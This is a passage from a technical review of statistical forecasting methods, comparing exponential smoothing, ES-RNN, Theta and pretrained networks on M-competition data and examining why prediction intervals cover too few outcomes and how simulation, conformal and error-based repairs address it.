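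Sharing information across series has worked better than this design. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent time series forecasting*, tested local and global models on more than 40,000 series of retail sales and parts demand. The most accurate was TiDE, a fairly small non-recurrent network that outputs the parameters of a count or Tweedie distribution for all future periods at once. It consistently beat the models fitted to single series. DeepAR and the largest networks were generally less accurate and took longer to run. Boosted trees, which have been very successful at point forecasts of retail sales, gave unstable results when forecasting a whole distribution.

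One of the local models in that 2025 study still uses a hidden Gaussian process behind the counts, combined with a Tweedie distribution and an approximation other than Laplace's. On the 30,490 Walmart series of the M5 competition, its scaled loss at the 90% quantile was 1.25, compared with 1.31 for iETS and 1.54 for the histogram of past sales. At the 99% quantile, its loss was 1.17, compared with 1.39 for iETS and 1.24 for the histogram.

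### Smoothing inside a network

The M4 forecasting competition of 2018 used 100,000 series from business, economics and other fields. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won it with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent network, now known as ES-RNN. Each series has its own smoothing parameters, level and seasonal ratios, while all series in a group share the network. The program divides recent observations by the level and the seasonal ratios, takes logarithms and feeds the results to the network. The forecast is

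level × seasonal ratio × network output

In ES-RNN, if the level is 200, the December ratio is 1.2 and the network output for December is 1.05, the forecast is 200 × 1.2 × 1.05 = 252. The network replaces the slope in Holt's method, so it can learn from thousands of series how growth usually continues or fades. Training adjusts the smoothing parameters and the network's weights together. Smoothing mainly prepares the data, and no distribution of shocks links the level to the observations, whereas in the deep state space model the network sets the parameters and the state space equations make the forecast.

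The 2018 forecasts still compare well. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Häußer, 2026) compares them with twelve other methods on M4 series with at most 20 years of data. It uses the competition's overall score, which averages two error measures relative to a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Lower scores are better, and the naive forecast scores 1.

| Method | 2,400 monthly series | 1,200 quarterly series |
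|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN | 0.858 | 0.883 |
| ETS | 0.916 | 0.900 |
| ARIMA | 0.914 | 0.917 |
| Recurrent network fitted to each series alone | 1.617 | 1.539 |

ES-RNN improved on ETS by 6% for monthly data but only 2% for quarterly data. The simple recurrent network, which the competition's organisers fitted to each series separately, was far worse than the naive forecast. ES-RNN differs from that network in several ways, so the gap in accuracy between them cannot be attributed to shared training alone.

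On 1,000 longer monthly series, Ebrahim and colleagues found that ES-RNN was still slightly ahead of three pretrained networks. ES-RNN scored 0.848 (lower is better), TiRex 0.855, Chronos-2 0.860 and TimesFM-3 0.862, while automatic ETS scored 0.900. A test of average ranks found no significant difference between ES-RNN and the three networks. Its lead is still notable because Smyl submitted his forecasts before the test data were public, while the pretrained networks may have seen some of the series during training. The second-placed M4 entry scored better than all of these, at 0.831. It was also trained on many series, but it used that training to set the weights in an average of standard forecasting methods.

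None of this evidence covers intermittent demand, because the M4 organisers left out series with zeros or very low values. ES-RNN would need changes to handle zeros, because it takes logarithms and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

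## Accuracy and interval coverage on real series

On short monthly, quarterly and yearly series, smoothing models still forecast about as accurately as most newer methods. Their prediction intervals have been less reliable, with nominal 95% intervals containing as few as 71% of outcomes on competition data.

### The M competitions

The Theta method won the M3 competition, whose results appeared in 2000, as Spiliotis, Nikolopoulos and Assimakopoulos (2019), in *Tales from tails*, recount. It is a close relative of simple exponential smoothing. The forecaster removes any seasonal pattern, smooths the remaining series to get a level ℓ_n, and fits a straight line with slope b to all n observations. The forecast is

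ℓ_n + (b/2)[h − 1 + (1 − (1 − α)^n)/α]

Suppose sales rise by 3 units every month and α = 0.3. In a long series, simple smoothing forecasts 10 units too low for the next month and falls 3 units further behind with each extra month. Theta adds 5 units for the first month and another 1.5 for each later one, which halves the error. Like damping, this is a compromise between ignoring the trend and projecting it in full.

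freerangestats.info's *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* compares Theta with automatic ETS and ARIMA models on 756 quarterly M3 series. The measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the average error by the average size of past changes in the series.

| Quarters ahead | Theta | ETS | ARIMA | Average of ARIMA and ETS | Repeating the last observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
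| 2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 1.35 | 1.44 | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.74 |
| 8 | 1.62 | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.87 |

At eight quarters, Theta's error was 11% lower than that of ETS. Averaging the ARIMA and ETS forecasts was more accurate than using either alone at every horizon. ETS was 31% better than repeating the last observation at two quarters, but no better at four and only 3% better at eight. At four and eight quarters, the last observation comes from the same season as the target, so ETS's advantage on these series seems to come largely from its seasonal component.

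Methods that learn from many series at once did best in the next two competitions. Smyl's hybrid of smoothing and a neural network won M4 in 2018, and boosted trees dominated M5, which used Walmart's retail sales. Unlike the earlier competitions, M5 included prices, promotions and many days without sales, which plain smoothing handles badly.

### Thirteen methods on M4 data

Besides the overall scores given earlier, Häußer's 2026 benchmark reports scaled errors and computing times for the same 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly M4 series. The forecasts covered the next 18 months or 8 quarters. Häußer was mainly interested in the echo state network, a recurrent network with random, fixed internal connections. Training sets only the weights that turn the network's internal values into a forecast. In the benchmark, its only input was the previous observation.

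| Method | Monthly MASE, mean | Monthly MASE, median | Seconds per monthly series | Quarterly MASE, mean | Quarterly MASE, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN | 0.870 | 0.679 | – | 1.097 | 0.813 |
| ARIMA | 0.897 | 0.733 | 0.41 | 1.139 | 0.872 |
| Echo state network | 0.898 | 0.723 | 0.36 | 1.111 | 0.875 |
| TBATS | 0.899 | 0.718 | 1.00 | 1.160 | 0.879 |
| ETS | 0.905 | 0.713 | 0.28 | 1.121 | 0.868 |
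| Theta | 0.911 | 0.724 | 0.04 | 1.171 | 0.922 |
| Seasonally adjusted naive | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.03 | 1.286 | 1.027 |

ETS had the second-lowest median error at both frequencies, after ES-RNN. Its mean error was less good on monthly data, which suggests that it does well on a typical series but very badly on a few. But the gaps are small, and tests on individual series found no significant difference between the echo state network and ETS, ARIMA or TBATS at either frequency. ES-RNN was significantly better than the echo state network on monthly data but not on quarterly data.

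At these speeds, 48,000 monthly series of similar length would take about half an hour with Theta, 3.7 hours with ETS and 13 hours with TBATS. The echo state network's time excludes the search for good settings, which required 4.75 million fits on a separate set of series. Häußer took the ES-RNN forecasts from the competition, so ES-RNN has no comparable time.

These series suit exponential smoothing because most have a strong trend and fairly weak seasonality, and none is intermittent. The results do not apply to heavily promoted products or to hourly data with several cycles, where ETS did very badly in the Merlion tests.

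### Smoothing against a pretrained network

Chronos-2 is a large network pretrained on many series, so it can forecast a new one without further fitting. Montero-Manso and Scharth compared it with the entrants in the M1 competition and with their own neural estimator of additive ETS models, which they trained only on simulated series. The table gives median absolute percentage errors for the competition's 1,001 series.

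| Method | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 4 | h = 6 | h = 8 | h = 12 | h = 15 | h = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural estimator of ETS | 4.3 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 10.8 | 11.9 |
| Winters' method | 4.4 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Chronos-2 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.2 |
| Seasonally adjusted naive | 4.8 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 12.6 |

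Winters' method (1960) was more accurate than Chronos-2 up to six periods ahead and about as accurate at longer horizons. At the short horizons, Chronos-2 was hardly more accurate than the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. The gap between Chronos-2 and Winters' method disappeared at horizon 8, which no longer includes the yearly series. Chronos-2 may therefore have had the most trouble with yearly data, which offer few observations per series.

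With the neural estimator's better parameter estimates, a simple additive smoothing model was more accurate than Chronos-2, a far larger network, at every horizon. Montero-Manso and Scharth say the estimator also outperformed all the competition entrants at most horizons, but this is true only if ties count. Of the ten horizons they list, it was the most accurate at four, tied for first at three and was less accurate than at least one older method at three.

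Pretrained networks did better than smoothing on longer series. In the test by Ebrahim and colleagues on 1,000 monthly M4 series, three pretrained networks had overall error scores 4% to 5% lower than automatic ETS. This may be because pretrained networks need a fairly long history to recognise a pattern, but the two studies also differ in their data and error measures. Smoothing is therefore most competitive on short series with a clear trend and at most one seasonal cycle.

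### Rare large errors

Average accuracy can hide the most costly errors. Spiliotis and colleagues compared two methods on 100 randomly chosen M3 series. Method A had a slightly lower average percentage error than method B, 12.27% against 12.42%, but its largest error was 80.6%, compared with 46.3% for B. A firm that could not survive an 80% error would prefer B.

Montero-Manso and Scharth designed one version of their neural estimator specifically to limit large errors. On yearly M3 series, its errors were slightly larger than those of maximum likelihood where both methods did well, but smaller in the upper half of the error distribution. Its largest squared error was about 85% of that of maximum likelihood.

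### How to measure coverage

To measure coverage, a researcher hides the last part of each series, computes intervals from the rest, and counts how many hidden values fall inside. If 1,000 independent series each provide one 95% interval, the measured coverage has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. Series from the same economy or company often move together, which makes the margin wider.

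Coverage alone does not show whether an interval is useful, since a very wide interval contains almost any outcome. The M4 competition popularised a score that combines coverage with width, where lower is better, and R-bloggers' *How confident are you?* (2019) gives the formula. For a 95% interval, the score is the width plus 40 times any distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

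The level model's 95% interval in the earlier example ran from 72 to 128, a width of 56. If the outcome is 138, it lies 10 above the interval and the score is 56 + 400 = 456. An interval from 60 to 140 would score 80. If the outcome is 100, both intervals contain it and the narrower one has the better score, 56 compared with 80.

### How far the intervals fall short

The first large test of interval coverage used the 1,001 series of the M1 competition. In *Confidence intervals*, Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987) found that the intervals contained about the right share of the data used to fit the models, but far more of the later observations fell outside them. This happened for most series, horizons and methods. They also supplied tables to help users construct more realistic intervals.

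Hyndman and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2002 for the state space versions, using M1 and M3 data. Hyndman summarizes the result in *Prediction intervals too narrow*, on R-bloggers, saying that nominal 95% intervals from ETS models may contain only 71% to 87% of outcomes.

These figures imply large errors in the estimated spread. If forecast errors are normal and centred on zero, their true standard deviation is 1.3 times the estimate when coverage is 87% and 1.85 times the estimate when coverage is 71%. With the same errors in spread, nominal 80% intervals would also cover too few outcomes, between 51% and 68% by calculation rather than measurement.

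Coverage can depend strongly on α and the horizon, as Boyd and Tomé (2026) show in *Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing as a Configurable, Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Adaptive Radiotherapy*. They used 340 series from 55 courses of cancer treatment, each recording the average dose that a healthy organ received at each session. They fixed α in advance and forecast the total dose over the remaining sessions, using the level model's variance for a total. The table gives the approximate coverage of their 95% intervals.

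| Setting | 5 sessions left | 20 sessions left |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past doses | 75% | 39% |
| α = 0.1 | 88% | 74% |
| α = 0.3 | near 95% | near 95% |
| α = 0.4 or more | 98–100% | 98–100% |

The method in the first row treats doses as independent values around a fixed mean. Its coverage is only 39%, and most of the shortfall must come from real changes in the dose level during treatment, which a fixed mean cannot follow. The formula also ignores uncertainty about the mean, but with 15 sessions completed, 20 left and truly independent doses, that omission would reduce coverage only to about 80%.

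High values of α made the intervals too wide instead. With 20 sessions left, interval width at α = 1 averaged 23% of the projected total dose for the course, compared with 2% for the fixed mean. Boyd and Tomé therefore warn against choosing α by coverage alone. The 340 results are also not fully independent, because the data include several organs per patient.

### Where the shortfall comes from

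The variance formula accounts for future shocks but not for estimation error. Hyndman shows the effect of this omission using a random walk with constant drift, which is ETS(A,A,N) with α = 1 and β = 0. He simulates 50 observations with a shock standard deviation of 4 and forecasts 40 periods ahead. If the drift were known, the 95% interval would extend 49.6 units on either side of the forecast. Allowing for the error in estimating the drift from the 49 changes between observations raises this to 66.8 units.

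The narrower interval would contain the outcome 85% of the time. One period ahead, the same allowance widens the interval by only 1%, because an error in the drift has had no time to build up.

In 1997, Snyder and colleagues measured how parameter estimation affects interval coverage for the additive Holt-Winters model. They generated series from the model and always fitted the correct model, so only estimation error could reduce coverage. The next table shows coverage as a percentage of the nominal level, averaged over 90%, 95% and 99% intervals. A value of 80 would mean that a 95% interval contains 76% of outcomes. The "plug-in" intervals treat the estimated parameters as the true ones. The other two columns show results for corrected intervals, explained below.

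| Test | Plug-in | Linear approximation | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 16 observations | 68 | 84 | 89 |
| Quarterly, 36 observations | 83 | 89 | 91 |
| Quarterly, 72 observations | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| Monthly, 36 observations | 76 | 83 | 96 |
| Monthly, 72 observations | 90 | 93 | 95 |
| Quarterly, 1 quarter ahead | 88 | 95 | 97 |
| Quarterly, 8 quarters ahead | 78 | 86 | 88 |
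| Monthly, 1 month ahead | 82 | 91 | 97 |
| Monthly, 24 months ahead | 88 | 91 | 95 |

Estimation error alone removed almost a third of the coverage with four years of quarterly data, and 8% with 18 years. On real series, 95% intervals had coverage of 71% to 87%, which is 75% to 92% of the nominal level. Estimation error could therefore explain the whole shortfall in short series, but in long series the lower end of that range needs another explanation, such as a poor choice of model or a change in the series.

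Coverage fell with the horizon for quarterly data but not for monthly data. In the monthly average, errors in opposite directions offset each other. At 24 months, 22% of the plug-in results were at the highest possible coverage, which suggests that many intervals were too wide while others were far too narrow. An error in a smoothing parameter can make an interval too wide or too narrow, and the effect grows with the horizon. The study also tested a textbook rule of thumb, which did far worse, with coverage at 24 months of only 45% of the nominal level.

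Snyder and colleagues preferred medians to these averages because a few very poor cases pulled the averages down. For plug-in intervals on quarterly data, median coverage was 89% and average coverage was 81%. The poor cases also affect a firm that forecasts thousands of products, so the average is a better guide for such a firm.

Non-normal errors may matter less for interval coverage than people expect. Spiliotis and colleagues stress that real forecast errors are asymmetric and far from normal, which affects stock control. But when Snyder and colleagues made a fifth of the shocks twice as large on average, the coverage of plug-in intervals barely changed. With the correct standard deviation, a 95% interval based on the normal distribution still contains 94.6% of such shocks. Asymmetry is a bigger problem because it can put most of the misses on one side, so an interval that contains 95%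 of outcomes may still give a shop the wrong upper limit for its stock.

### Repairs that simulate estimation error

Snyder and colleagues' Bayesian simulation replaces the single set of estimates with many plausible ones. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw a shock variance σ² from its approximate distribution given the data.
2. Draw smoothing parameters from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, and replace negative values with zero.
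3. Simulate future observations from the model with these values.

The interval comes from the combined simulations. The method keeps the starting states fixed because varying them made little difference and caused numerical problems with monthly data. The method took less than a minute per series on a personal computer in 1997.

The linear approximation avoids simulation by treating the forecasts as linear functions of the smoothing parameters near their estimates and adding the resulting variance to that of the future shocks. It omits uncertainty about σ, which may be one reason its intervals stayed narrower. With 72 observations the two corrections performed almost equally well, so the simpler one is enough for longer series.

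A year earlier, Snyder and Grose had tested a bootstrap that refits the model to artificial series and can handle limits on the parameters without special formulas. Its intervals were least reliable when the true smoothing parameters were in the middle of the range, and more reliable when they were near zero or one. Neither study allowed for the possibility that the forecaster had chosen the wrong type of model.

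Bagging can include some of that uncertainty. The forecaster creates many variants of the series by reshuffling blocks of its irregular component, selects and fits an ETS model for each variant, and averages the forecasts. The variants may lead to different models, so the result depends less on a single choice. But bagging is mainly meant to improve point forecasts. The spread of the individual forecasts leaves out future shocks, so it is not a prediction interval by itself. The forecaster has to simulate a future path from each fitted model to include those shocks.

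### Repairs that use past errors

Several later methods build on Williams and Goodman's idea of basing intervals on past errors. *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts* (Gardner, 1988) computes the variance of the errors at each horizon during fitting and applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of large deviations for any distribution with a finite variance. A guaranteed 95% interval needs 4.47 standard deviations on either side, instead of the 1.96 needed for normal errors, so it is 2.3 times as wide.

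The Chebyshev interval is much wider than necessary if the errors are close to normal. Even if their true standard deviation were 1.85 times the estimate, the interval would contain more than 98% of them. Using it to protect against an unknown distribution means holding far more stock than most firms need.

Empirical quantiles give narrower intervals. If the forecast is 100 and 95% of past one-step errors lie between −18 and +31, with 2.5% beyond each limit, the interval is 82 to 131. Basic conformal prediction uses the absolute size of past errors instead. If 95% of them were no larger than 27, the interval is 73 to 127. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage when the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in the series breaks this condition. A 95% conformal interval also needs at least 19 past errors, more than many yearly series have.

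*Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, from August 2026, compares four such repairs on 14,407 monthly M4 series, each 27 years long. Besides the two just described, it tests quantile regression, which lets the limits depend on the size of the forecast, and a GARCH model, which widens the distribution after a run of large errors. The forecasts cover 1 to 12 months ahead.

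Each repair uses either in-sample errors, which are left after fitting the model to all the data so far, or out-of-sample errors, which come from refitting the model every month and forecasting the next one. In both cases, the study widens the distribution at longer horizons using the model's variance formula. For the level model with α = 0.3, the standard deviation at 12 months is 1.41 times the one-step value, so the interval of 82 to 131 becomes 75 to 144.

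The table shows how much each repair improved the forecast distributions from automatic ETS, as measured by the continuous ranked probability score (twice the average quantile loss over 99 quantiles).

| Repair | In-sample errors | Out-of-sample errors |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical quantiles | 3.25% | 1.76% |
| Conformal prediction | 3.14% | 1.79% |
| Quantile regression | 0.52% | 2.30% |
| GARCH | 0.21% | 0.02% |

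For Theta and ARIMA forecasts, quantile regression with in-sample errors was the best correction, with gains of 4.6% and 4.5% respectively. For ETS, the best correction depended on the horizon. GARCH with out-of-sample errors was best at one month, quantile regression with out-of-sample errors at three months, conformal prediction with in-sample errors at six months, and empirical quantiles of in-sample errors at nine and twelve months.

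Gains this small can reflect a large improvement in interval coverage, because the score is not very sensitive to errors in spread. If the errors are normal and the estimated standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.3, correcting it raises the coverage of a 95% interval from 87% to 95% but improves the score by only 1.5%. If it is too small by a factor of 1.85, correcting it improves the score by 6%.

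The study does not report coverage, and its in-sample adjustments could not have corrected a general underestimate of the spread. They rescale the past errors to match the standard deviation from the ETS formula, so they change the shape and centre of the distribution but keep its width. Most of the in-sample gain must therefore come from replacing the normal distribution's shape. The out-of-sample versions can correct the width one month ahead, but they still rely on the model for how the width grows at longer horizons.

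In-sample errors did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which is surprising because they come from data the model has already fitted. The long series probably helped, since with 312 observations estimation error is small and in-sample errors differ little from real forecast errors. The earliest out-of-sample errors came from models fitted to only 72 months, so they may exaggerate the errors of a model fitted to the full history. The out-of-sample versions also used 72 fewer errors. The ranking could be different on series of three or four years, where estimation error is large.

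In-sample errors also take much less time to compute. Fitting ETS once took 0.45 seconds per series, and computing the empirical quantiles added 0.0002 seconds. Recreating the past forecasts took 83 seconds per series, or about two weeks for all 14,407 series on a single processor thread. A firm that has stored its old forecasts can skip this step and use their actual errors.
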